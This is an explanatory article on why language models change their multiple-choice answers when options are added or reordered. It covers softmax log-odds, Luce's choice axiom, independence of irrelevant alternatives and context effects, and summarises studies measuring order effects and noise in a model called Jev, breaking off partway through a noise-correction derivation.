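# When Added Options Change a Language Model's Answer: Preference Instability in Multiple-Choice Tasks and the Stability of Reasoning

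## Multiple-choice answers and what counts as a change of preference

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It shows preference instability when it ranks the same answers differently after the list of options changes in a way that should not matter. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark a letter without interpreting a sentence. Companies use the same format to route customer messages or have a model pick a tool from a menu.

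Suppose a model picks Canberra over Sydney as the capital of Australia, then picks Sydney once the list also includes Auckland, a city in New Zealand. Adding Auckland gives no reason to prefer Sydney. The model may have known the answer but changed it because of the longer list, or it may have guessed both times. *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026) named preference instability and distinguished it from missing knowledge and insufficient reasoning as a source of wrong answers. To tell these causes apart, we need to consider how a model arrives at a letter and what counts as a changed preference. Here, the option set is the list of answers that comes with a question, and a distractor is a wrong option in that list.

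### From a list of options to a letter

The prompt is a single block of text containing the question, followed by the options, each labelled with a letter. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It then scores how well each token in the vocabulary, including the letters A, B, C and D, would continue the text.

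Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, take the scoring apart. The network computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each position in the prompt, and it uses the vector at the last position, h, to predict what follows. Each vocabulary token i has a vector of its own, wᵢ, and a constant, bᵢ, both fixed once training ends. The score is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

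where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. Only h varies with the prompt. The network builds it through attention, an operation that mixes in information from earlier positions and gives more weight to those that match best. When the model scores the letter A, h can therefore carry information about the text beside B, C and D as well. The usual design does not give an option a score that stays put while the rest of the list changes.

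Softmax, a standard function in statistics, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The program can then take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

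If the model has to answer at once, the next token is its answer. The standard procedure, described in *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is to take the probabilities of the option letters alone and rescale them to add up to 1. Rescaling is necessary because softmax gives every token some probability, so some of it always falls on tokens outside the menu, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Rescaling multiplies every letter's probability by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change.

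*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this shortcut can misread the model's answer. The reply may open with words such as "I believe" before giving the letter, or with "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C". For similar reasons, *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) advises against relying on the first token alone and recommends inspecting the text the model writes.

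Many models write out their reasoning before they give a letter. The model produces this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, by the same loop, in which it scores the vocabulary, the program selects a token, and that token joins the context for the next round of scoring. The final letter therefore depends on the trace as well as the prompt. If the trace ends with "so the answer must be" and the text of option B, the letter B may have a probability near 1, even though another run could produce a different trace and a different letter. A letter's probability after one trace is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would choose it over many runs. Finding the preferred answer of a model that reasons first requires running the same prompt many times and counting how often it chooses each answer.

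### What "preference" assumes

The preferred answer is the option to which the model gives the highest probability, or which it picks most often over repeated requests. This definition doesn't require the model to want anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences through choice and drop all reference to mental states. Economists mostly still treat a preference as something in a person's mind, but Samuelson's approach is more convenient for language models because we can count a model's answers without settling whether it wants anything. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) likewise treat preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, and so avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

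A preference is a disposition, so a single choice is not enough to establish one. If a model picks Canberra once, the claim that it prefers Canberra means that it would pick Canberra again under the same conditions. This definition covers factual questions, though "preference" may sound odd there, since a model that ranks Canberra above Sydney is presumably drawing on what it learned about Australia. It also covers questions with no correct answer, such as which of two investments to make. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model may reason well and still show no stable preference when the choice involves trade-offs.

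### Dilution, odds shift and answer switch

A model answering a two-option question at temperature 1 might give option A a score of 2.0 and option B a score of 1.5. Softmax computes exp(2.0) = 7.39 and exp(1.5) = 4.48, which add up to 11.87. Option A therefore gets 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%, and option B gets 38%. If we add option C with a score of 1.0 and the first two scores stay the same, the total rises by exp(1.0) = 2.72 to 14.59. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 51%, 31% and 19%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

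The model's probability for A has dropped by more than ten percentage points, but A and B have each kept the same fraction of their earlier probability, about 81%, so A is still 1.65 times as probable as B. This is dilution, in which a new option takes some of the probability without changing the ratios between the old options. A drop in the right answer's probability therefore does not by itself show that the model has become less sure of it relative to any particular rival.

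The ratio of two probabilities is the odds, and researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-odds:

L = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

The softmax denominators cancel, so at temperature 1 the log-odds of A over B equal the difference between their scores, here 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Log-odds are measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72, and adding 0.69 nats doubles them. At zero the two options are equally probable, and at negative values B is more probable. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measure the effect of an added option by subtracting the log-odds in the shorter list from the log-odds in the longer one. Pure dilution gives a difference of zero, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

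An odds shift is any other result. The table compares the dilution case with two invented cases in which adding C also changes the scores of A and B.

| Case | Scores (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Odds of A to B | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 2.0, 1.5 | 62%, 38% | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| C added: dilution only | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| C added: odds shift | 1.8, 1.6, 1.0 | 44%, 36%, 20% | 1.22 | 0.2 |
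| C added: answer switch | 1.6, 1.8, 1.0 | 36%, 44%, 20% | 0.82 | −0.2 |

In the third row the model still prefers A, but by less, and a test that recorded only the chosen letter would miss the change. In the last row the log-odds have crossed zero, so the model now prefers B. This is an answer switch, a change in which of the original options the model prefers. Every answer switch involves an odds shift, but whether a shift produces a switch depends on the starting margin. In the last row the log-odds move by 0.7 nats, enough to overturn A's lead of 0.5. If A had started 3 nats ahead, with 95% of the probability, the same shift would have left it with about 91% of the combined probability of A and B.

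Fixed scores can never produce a switch between A and B. If their scores stay at 2.0 and 1.5, the odds of A over B are exp(0.5) = 1.65 however many options are added. An added option C with a score of 2.5 would take 51% and become the answer, but A would keep its lead over B. Teng and colleagues state the general rule that when each score depends on one option alone, adding an option can change the answer only to that option. The rule holds at any temperature, because temperature divides every score by the same number. Temperature does change the size of the gap between A and B (at T = 0.5 the log-odds in the example double to 1 nat), so a comparison between two lists has to use the same temperature for both.

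When a model switches from A to B after C is added, either the new list changed the scores or the output varied between runs. The new list can change the scores through C's content or because inserting C moved other options to new letters and positions.

The second possibility can produce many apparent switches. In the dilution case, where the scores stay the same, suppose we draw one letter at random from each list using the model's probabilities. The chance of getting A from the short list and B from the long one is 62% × 31%, or about 19%. The chance of getting B and then A is 38% × 51%, also about 19%. More than a third of such pairs would therefore look like a switch between the original options, about equally often in each direction, even though the model's preference hasn't changed.

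Greedy decoding removes the random draw, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs (2025)* notes that it should in theory give the same output each time. In practice, a provider's server processes many users' requests together, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. Identical requests can then produce very slightly different scores, which can change the chosen letter when two options are nearly tied.

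### Five explanations, and what removing the distractors should do to each

A wrong or changed answer has at least five possible explanations. Removing distractors helps to distinguish them, but a rise in accuracy alone does little to show which is correct, because a shorter list makes the right answer more likely under almost any of the five.

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge and guesses evenly among the options will be right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two, so its accuracy doubles even though it has learned nothing. If missing knowledge explains the errors, one would expect no gain beyond this chance effect, and no improvement when the model has to answer without options.

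However, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still answer consistently. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) treats scattered or highly uncertain answers as the sign of missing knowledge, but Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, consider questions about passages that give a familiar word a special meaning. A model that has not seen the definition may apply the usual meaning every time and repeat the same wrong answer. Removing the option that fits the usual meaning would then force the model to choose another, perhaps the right one, though it would still lack the definition. Removing other distractors should make no difference.

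Failure on the open question also does not prove that the knowledge is absent. *The Shape of Wisdom (2026)* counts such a failure as a "near miss" if the model, when given a list of options, picks the right one in at least three of four orderings, and as a "gap" otherwise. In a near miss, the model can identify an answer that it did not produce unaided. A gap is better evidence that the knowledge is absent.

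In a faulty derivation, the model has the facts it needs but reasons from them incorrectly. For example, a jacket costs £80 and is reduced by 25%, then by a further 10% off the reduced price. The right answer is £54, but a model that adds the two discounts and takes off 35% gets £52. If £52 is on the list, the model should choose it whether there are two options or ten, and its trace should contain the same error each time. If £52 is removed, the model may choose £54 as the nearest figure. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, include this pattern, in which a nearly correct result leads to the correct option, among the errors they classify. The score improves even though the reasoning is still wrong, so one has to read the trace to notice the error.

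Song and colleagues score the reasoning and the final selection separately, so they can also identify the reverse case, a selection failure, in which the model's knowledge and derivation support the right answer but it chooses another. For example, the model might derive £54 but select the letter for £52. Some of these errors are slips in the last step, such as a misplaced decimal point. Others occur when the right choice is "something else" and the model keeps recalculating to match one of the listed numbers. If the distractors caused the failure, removing them should restore the correct choice without changing the derivation.

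Selection failure is the explanation closest to preference instability, but a single list is enough to diagnose it, while identifying instability requires comparing the model's answers on two lists. Instability can also be a change from a wrong answer to a right one. A model that derives £54 but picks £52 from both the long list and the short one has failed at selection twice, but its preference is stable.

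Repeat noise is variation between answers to identical requests. If it fully explains the changes in answers, the answer should vary about as much when the list of options stays the same. Removing a distractor will still raise the share of correct answers under sampling, because it undoes dilution. In the example above, removing C raises A's share from 51% back to 62%. The log-odds between A and B should not change, apart from noise.

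Finally, the question may have two defensible answers. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues give the example of a woman who was always helping at a senior centre. The model must say what this brought her, and the last two options left are "happiness" and "satisfaction", only one of which the answer key accepts. Removing the implausible options does not help, because both good answers remain and the model may still choose either. Removing either good answer should make the model choose the other confidently. People shown only these two options should also disagree with one another. If they all choose the same one, the model's hesitation needs a different explanation.

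## When an added option should leave a choice unchanged

A changed ranking is a sign of instability only if the added option gave no good reason for the change. Psychologists and economists studied this condition in human choices long before anyone tested language models. They usually start from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959).

### Luce's choice axiom

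Let P(A | S) be the probability that someone picks option A from a list S, and let R be a shorter list whose options all appear in S. Luce's axiom is

P(A | S) = P(R | S) × P(A | R)

where P(R | S) is the probability that the choice from S falls on some member of R. Suppose a person picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The choice falls on A or B 90% of the time, so the axiom requires this person to pick A with probability 60/90, or two thirds, when only A and B are available.

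Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follows in one step. Write the same equation for B and divide the first by the second. The term P(R | S) cancels, leaving

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | R) / P(B | R)

In the example, the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 with or without C. (The division needs probabilities above zero, and Luce dealt with options that nobody ever picks separately.) Constant odds also let us give each option a fixed positive strength, v. We set one option's strength to 1 and every other option's strength to its odds against that one. The probability of A is then its share of the total strength on the list:

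P(A | S) = v_A / Σⱼ vⱼ

*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that this formula is equivalent to the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice. If we set v = exp(z / T), it is also the softmax function.

Language models need not obey the axiom, even though their probabilities on any single list fit the formula. Any set of positive probabilities on one list fits it, because the probabilities themselves can serve as the strengths. The axiom only restricts how probabilities on different lists relate, and a language model computes new scores for each list. Testing the axiom in full takes a lot of data, because Luce's original characterization requires choices from every possible list. Four options make 11 lists of two or more, and ten options make 1,013. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* gives a characterization that applies to whatever collection of lists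 an experimenter has.

### Regularity and Sen's conditions

Regularity, a weaker requirement than constant odds, holds if adding an option never raises the probability of another. Luce's axiom implies regularity, since P(R | S) is at most 1 and so P(A | S) cannot exceed P(A | R). Regularity does not imply Luce's axiom. If A and B start at 50% each and C takes 20 percentage points from B alone, neither A nor B gains, but the odds of A over B rise from 1 to 1.67.

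A failure of regularity is harder to explain by random variation in preferences than a shift in odds is. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models in which a person drawn at random from a population picks the option they rank highest. Adding C cannot make A more likely to be chosen, because anyone who ranks A first on the longer list also ranks A first on the shorter one. The same argument applies to a language model if each run amounts to drawing a ranking at random, regardless of which options are listed, and choosing the listed option that ranks highest. Such variation can change the odds between A and B when C is added, but it can't raise A's probability.

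Often only the chosen option is recorded, without probabilities. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) examines two conditions that economists apply to such choices. One of these, the contraction condition, requires that an option chosen from a long list also be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. So if a model picks A from {A, B}, adding C can change the answer to C but not to B.

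The expansion condition requires that an option chosen from each of several lists be among those chosen from the combined list. If A wins against B and also against C, it should win when all three are present. The contraction condition already guarantees this when every list yields exactly one answer, so the expansion condition adds a requirement only when there are ties. Suppose A ties with both B and C in pairs, but B alone wins from the list of three. This pattern satisfies the contraction condition but violates the expansion condition. Ties are common in the hosted model that Rajput and colleagues tested, because it returns probabilities in steps of 0.01.

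### The clone objection

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a listener who, offered recordings of a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, picks the Debussy three times in five. Suppose a second recording of the same symphony is added, with a different conductor. The listener doesn't care who conducts, so the second recording is a clone, an added option that means the same as one already present. Under Luce's axiom, the three recordings have strengths 3, 2 and 2, so the probability of choosing the Debussy falls from 3/5 to 3/7. The listener would now choose Beethoven more often than not, only because there are two recordings of the symphony.

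The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different account in 1972. In *Elimination by aspects*, the encyclopedia entry on Tversky's theory, a traveller choosing a hotel first rules out everything under three stars, then anything too far from the beach, then compares guest reviews, until one hotel is left. In the mathematical version, the chooser draws a feature (an "aspect", in Tversky's term) at random, with a probability proportional to its importance, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats the process until one option remains. For Debreu's listener, "Debussy" has a weight of 3 and "Beethoven" a weight of 2. The listener draws "Debussy" three times in five. The other two times, the listener draws "Beethoven" and then picks one of the two Beethoven recordings at random.

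| | Debussy | Beethoven, first recording | Beethoven, second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recordings on offer | 60% | 40% | – |
| Clone added, Luce's axiom | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Clone added, elimination by aspects | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The theories also make different predictions about the log-odds of choosing the Debussy over the first Beethoven recording. Luce's axiom predicts no change, while elimination by aspects predicts a rise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If we add the probabilities of the two Beethoven recordings before comparing them with the Debussy, Luce's axiom predicts a fall of 0.69 nats and elimination by aspects predicts no change. Rajput and colleagues tested this contrast on a language model, using a paraphrase as the clone, and the result lay between the two predictions.

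An intermediate result can be consistent with Tversky's theory if the clone is imperfect. Suppose the two Beethoven recordings share a feature with a weight of 1.5, and each has its own feature with a weight of 0.5. The Debussy, with a weight of 3, still wins 60% of the time against either one alone. Against both, its chance of winning is 3/5.5, or about 55%, which is between Luce's 43% and the 60% for a perfect clone.

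Adding a clone can also change the most frequent answer without changing the underlying preference. Suppose the shop instead adds a second recording of the Debussy. Under elimination by aspects, the two Debussy recordings get 30% each and the Beethoven keeps its 40%. The most frequent single choice switches from Debussy to Beethoven, so the contraction condition fails, though regularity holds. But the listener still chooses Debussy as often as before. When an added option restates an old one, we should therefore add their probabilities before deciding that a preference has changed.

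Xu and colleagues extend the objection to text. They argue that human preferences between texts generally violate IIA, because almost any message can be reworded with nearly the same meaning, for example by replacing "cat" with "feline". This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people pick the best of several replies and a second model, the reward model, learns from those picks to score replies. Reward models usually rely on Luce's formula. Suppose people see one reply from GPT-3.5 and three similar ones from the stronger GPT-4, and 70% of them prefer the GPT-4 style. Their choices are split among three replies, so each GPT-4 reply gets about 23% while the GPT-3.5 reply gets 30%, and the formula rates the GPT-3.5 reply highest. Xu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such lists scored GPT-3.5's replies higher, even though a large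 majority preferred GPT-4's. This did not happen when the training data compared only two replies at a time.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

People's choices also shift when the new option is not a clone. Psychologists distinguish three of these context effects by how the new option affects the original pair. Suppose hotel A is a 5-minute walk from the beach and has a guest rating of 7.0 out of 10, while hotel B is a 20-minute walk away and has a rating of 9.0. Travellers choose each half the time. The percentages in the table are invented to show the direction of each effect.

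| Effect | Added hotel C | Shares (A, B, C) | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |
| Similarity | 22 minutes, rated 9.1 | 48%, 27%, 25% | 1.78 |
| Attraction | 25 minutes, rated 8.8 | 42%, 56%, 2% | 0.75 |
| Compromise | 40 minutes, rated 9.8 | 38%, 47%, 15% | 0.81 |

In the similarity effect, the new option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. This is a milder version of what a clone does, and elimination by aspects explains both in the same way.

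In the attraction effect, C is worse than B on both counts but has a better rating than A, so B dominates C and A does not. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Hardly anyone picks C, but in the table adding it raises B's share above the original 50%. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982 and presented it as a violation of regularity. Elimination by aspects also satisfies regularity, so the effect is a problem for Tversky as well as for Luce.

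In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, an extreme new option makes one of the old options the middle choice. Hotel C is the farthest from the beach and has the highest rating, so B falls between A and C. B gains relative to A, whether or not B's own share of choices rises.

In the first two rows with a hotel C, the added hotel is close to B, but it hurts B in the first row and helps B in the second. We can therefore tell little about an added option's effect from its resemblance to another option alone.

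A context effect can occur even when the chooser's ranking has not changed. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) models a buyer who has a fixed ranking but notices only some of the options, and noticing one option can remind the buyer of another. Suppose this buyer prefers B to A but overlooks B half the time. A new product that reminds the buyer of B will raise B's share, which violates regularity even though the ranking is the same. The paper's example is a Xiaomi electric car whose resemblance to a Porsche may have led some buyers to consider the Porsche.

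### When the list carries information

So far the added option has given the chooser no new information. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak and orders the salmon, doubting that the kitchen can cook a good steak. The waiter then mentions snails and frog's legs. The diner wants neither, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a skilled chef, so the diner switches to steak. The switch is sensible even though it violates the contraction condition.

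Sen used cases like this to argue that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without considering the chooser's aims, values or norms. In one example, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra offer reveals something about the acquaintance. In another, a guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but takes one if there are two. The guest chooses differently because taking an apple is no longer impolite, not because of anything learned about apples.

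Bossert and Suzumura (2008) reply in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* by building the norm into the theory. If we first remove the options that the norm forbids, the guest always picks the best remaining option, which is an apple when taking one is polite and nothing when it isn't. The guest prefers an apple to nothing in both cases.

An added option can reverse a choice by providing information, even when the correct answer is a matter of arithmetic. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a forum post, compares a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 with a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. By the post's estimate, the £30 bet has a slightly under 25% chance of winning, so it is worth less than £7.50 on average and the £10 bet is better. A third option is then added, a £20 bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. Multiplying this out shows that it is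 true, so the smallest prime factor is 71 and the £30 bet is now the best choice because it is certain to win.

The £20 bet is dominated, since the £30 bet wins whenever the £20 bet does and pays more. Adding the £20 bet therefore looks like the attraction effect, because an option that nobody should pick makes the option that dominates it more popular. The choices alone do not show whether the chooser learned something or was swayed because the £30 bet looked better by comparison.

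Exam options can carry information in the same way, by showing how to read an ambiguous question. Suppose a question asks for the temperature at which water freezes without giving a unit, and the options are 0 and 32, which are right in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a third option that is wrong on both scales can still indicate which unit is meant. Adding 100, the boiling point in Celsius, suggests that the answer is 0, while adding 212, the boiling point in Fahrenheit, suggests 32.

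A list of options can also indicate which sense of a word is intended. Both "an Indonesian island" and "a programming language" are good answers to "What is Java?", but adding "a web browser" favours the second. If a question asks how many days are in a year and offers 365 and 365.25, adding 364.75 suggests that the examiner wants 365.25.

An added option can give a clue about the answer key rather than the subject. If a list contains £54 and £52, adding £5.40 makes £54 look more likely, because examiners often create wrong answers by misplacing the decimal point in the right one. A test-taker who switches from £52 to £54 for this reason is reasoning well about exams, but the switch is weak evidence about their arithmetic.

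### How to test whether an option is irrelevant

The obvious defence of IIA is that these added options were not irrelevant. On this view, the diner first considered steak from an unknown kitchen and then steak from a good one, so the two choices were not between the same dishes. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* argues that a reversal is inconsistent with maximizing only if the options on the short list are the same as those on the long one, and that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide this and rely on intuition. If we may redescribe the options every time the list changes, no reversal will count as inconsistent, so we need to decide what would make an option irrelevant before looking at the answers.

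One reply to the forum post suggests giving the chooser all the information first. We show A, B and C, then ask for a choice from {A, B} and, separately, from {A, B, C}. The chooser then has any information C provides in both cases, so a consistent chooser should rank A and B the same way. For a language model, this means printing all three options in both prompts and stating in one of them that C is unavailable.

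A reversal under these conditions is good evidence of instability, but we can't safely infer stability from not finding one. Li and colleagues report that experiments on people have found attraction and compromise effects from decoys that participants could see but not choose. Such a decoy would have the same influence in both prompts, so comparing them would show the effect of being able to choose C but miss the effect of seeing it.

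A better test for factual questions is to write whatever C might reveal into both prompts and list C as an option in only one. If a question asks for the freezing point of water and offers 0 and 32, adding 212 suggests the Fahrenheit scale, so both prompts would say "in degrees Fahrenheit". If adding 212 then no longer changes the odds between 0 and 32, the model was probably responding to information before. If the odds still change by more than they vary between repeated runs, the model is responding to something it had no good reason to use. C should also be wrong on every reasonable reading of the question, and someone who knows the subject should judge A and B the same way with or without seeing C. Auckland meets both conditions as an added option in a question about the capital of Australia.

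Questions of taste have no answer key that fixes the ranking of A and B, so the prompt has to describe both options fully enough that C adds no information about them. Both versions of the restaurant question would say that the chef is excellent. Both versions of a choice between laptops would give every relevant specification and the usual price range, since a £2,000 laptop among the options could otherwise suggest that £900 is cheap. The experimenter must also check that C doesn't change what it means to choose A or B, as the second apple does. A dominated option is convenient because nobody has a reason to pick it, but the £20 bet shows that a dominated option can still be relevant.

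## Measuring the effect of one added option

If a model changes its answer when Auckland is added to a list of Canberra and Sydney, Auckland may not be the cause. We also need to know how often the answer changes when the same options are reordered (an order effect) and when the same request is repeated (repeat noise).

### Order effects and repeat noise

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that the order of the options affected the answers of 20 models. Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when the right answer was always A and fell to 41% when it was always D. They traced such effects mainly to the models' preference for particular letters.

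Position seems to matter at least as much as lettering in newer models. Teng and colleagues changed letters and positions separately in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Swapping the letters while keeping the options in place changed 14% of Qwen's answers and 9% of Gemma's. Moving the options while keeping each one's letter changed 23% and 12%.

The position of a new option therefore affects the result. In models that Teng and colleagues had trained on lists, adding an irrelevant option at the end, where it doesn't move the others, changed the choice among the original options 2–3% of the time. Adding a single option in the most damaging of three positions did so 6–9% of the time, although choosing that position after seeing the answers inflates the figure somewhat.

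Accuracy can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel out. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested 41 versions of generative models on 60 reasoning questions. Each version saw every question twice in its original form, once with new labels, and once in a new order. GPT-4o's score on the 50 questions with an objective answer was 39 both before and after the relabelling, even though five right answers became wrong, five wrong answers became right, and one wrong answer changed to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so random variation between runs could explain some of these eleven changes, but probably not all of them.

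The size of the order effect varied widely between models. In 18 versions that Satla and Nagaraj ran at a requested temperature of zero, reordering changed about 8 more answers per 100 than exact repetition did. In ten others at the same setting, it changed about 17 more. In 13 versions that they ran without specifying a temperature, the difference was below 1 per 100 and indistinguishable from zero. These groups contain different models, so comparing them does not show the effect of temperature.

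### Reordering the options given to Jev

Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any reasoning first. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Jev with twelve open models built to reproduce its behaviour and with six generative models, most of them set to low reasoning effort. The main test used 1,700 questions: 1,200 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam with four to ten options per question, and 500 from LEXam, a set of law exam questions with four to 32 options.

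Each model answered every question with the options in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Each option kept its identifier when it moved. Each model also answered every question eight times in the original order, and the two conditions shared the first request. Reordering and repetition therefore had the same number of chances to change an answer.

Song and colleagues call their main measure retention. It is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in every later order:

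retention = (questions answered correctly in all eight orders) / (questions answered correctly in the original order)

Jev 1.14 answered 860 questions correctly in the original order and 621 of those correctly in all eight orders, a retention rate of 72%. It missed the other 28% in at least one order. Its accuracy varied by about 1.5 percentage points across the eight orders.

When the order was reversed, Jev 1.14 changed its choice on 409 of 1,700 questions, or 24%. It lost 113 correct answers, gained 120 and switched from one wrong option to another on 176 questions, so accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Some of these changes are noise that would also appear if the same request were repeated. In a separate comparison, two different orders produced conflicting answers 13 points more often than two identical requests did, so noise probably explains less than half of the changes.

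The table shows how many initial successes each model lost at least once over eight requests.

| Model | Same order repeated | Eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2% | 27.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| Twelve Jev reproductions (range) | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash loses far more correct answers than Jev when the option order changes (last column), but it loses nearly as many when the order stays the same, so most of its instability is repeat noise. Jev answers identical requests fairly consistently, and most of its losses appear only when the options are reordered. The reproductions are an extreme case of this pattern. One of them never changed its answer to any question across eight identical requests, yet lost 23% of its initial successes when the order changed.

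The models are hard to compare when they first answer different questions correctly, because some of those questions may be easier than others. Song and colleagues therefore also looked at the 487 questions that both Jev versions and all six generative models got right at first. The Jev versions retained 84–85% of these correct answers, compared with 98% for GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the generative models, and 70% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The models also differ in training and design, so the comparison does not show that writing an answer protects it from order effects.

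A stable answer may still be wrong. More than a third of the answers that Jev gave in all eight orders were incorrect. Taking the most frequent of the eight answers raised its accuracy by only about one point over a single request, partly because Jev answered many of the unstable questions incorrectly in every order.

### Order effects in longer lists

Jev changed its choice at least once on about 21% of the law questions with four options and 68–74% of those with 32. However, the longer lists came with different questions, which may have been harder for other reasons. Jev's losses showed no steady trend between four and ten options. Among the ten-option questions, it lost 16–20% of its initial successes on the easy ones and 50–53% on the hard ones, so difficulty, or something correlated with it, matters even when the number of options stays the same.

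Losses were smaller with short lists and easy questions, but they still occurred. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam with four options per question, the two Jev versions lost 16% and 22% of their initial successes after reordering, compared with 4% and 7% after repetition. On a sample from MMLU-Pro, where they were right about 86% of the time, they lost 9% and 10% after reordering, compared with 1% and 3% after repetition.

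In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) added options to the same questions to separate the effect of list length from that of question content. They asked Qwen3-8B to categorize messages from bank customers, listing the right category with a growing number of wrong ones. Shuffling the options once changed 5% of the answers when there were two options and 17% when there were 20. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that generative models choose early options more often as the list grows, and this tendency could add to the effect of shuffling.

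Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to near-ties, which are more common in longer lists. To measure how close the options were without the influence of order, they had the model judge each option on its own. When the best option had less than 80% of the resulting probability, shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers. When it had at least 99.9%, shuffling changed 7%. The same order effect therefore changes more answers on harder questions, where near-ties are more common. The probability that the model reported after reading the whole list was a poor indicator of which answers would change, because it stayed above 90% in both groups.

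### The test of one added option

Rajput and colleagues tested whether adding an option changes Jev's odds between two answers already on the list. They pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting the data, and made 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13. Most items were short messages that Jev had to sort by purpose. They came from BANKING77, which contains bank customers' questions in 77 categories, and CLINC150, which contains requests in 150 categories. A smaller set of news articles served as a control.

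For each message, Rajput and colleagues paired the correct label, A, with B, the wrong label that Jev had rated most probable in a preliminary run with the full list. They then asked Jev to choose between A and B alone, and among A, B and an added label C. They measured shifts on the 647 messages, about a quarter of the total, for which A and B each had a probability of at least 5%. This excluded the many messages that Jev sorts with near certainty, so the shifts describe only contested cases.

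Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so it can give an option exactly zero, which would make the log-odds infinite. To avoid this, Rajput and colleagues added 0.005 to both probabilities:

L = ln( (P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005) )

They controlled for position by averaging L over two orders, one with A before B and one with B before A. If being listed first adds d to an option's log-odds, the two orders give L + d and L − d, which average to L. In the main comparison C came last, so A and B occupied the same two places with or without C. The options had names instead of letters, so adding one didn't change any labels.

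### Subtracting the noise

Repeat noise remains, and averaging does not remove it from a measure of the size of a shift. If Jev's log-odds rise by 0.1 on one message and fall by 0.1 on another by chance, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.1. By this measure, any noisy model would seem to respond to the added option.

Let s be the true shift for a message, and suppose the measured log-odds contain independent random errors, with variance σ₂² for the list of two and σ₃² for the list of three. The measured shift ΔL then has an average square of

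E[ΔL²] = s² + σ₂² + σ₃²

To estimate the noise terms, Rajput and colleagues measured every list twice. Let n₂ and n₃ be the differences between the two measurements of the shorter and the longer list. These contain no true shift, only two errors each, so their average squares are 2σ₂² and 2σ₃². Half their sum is therefore the noise in ΔL², on average, and subtracting it gives the squared excess:

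y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

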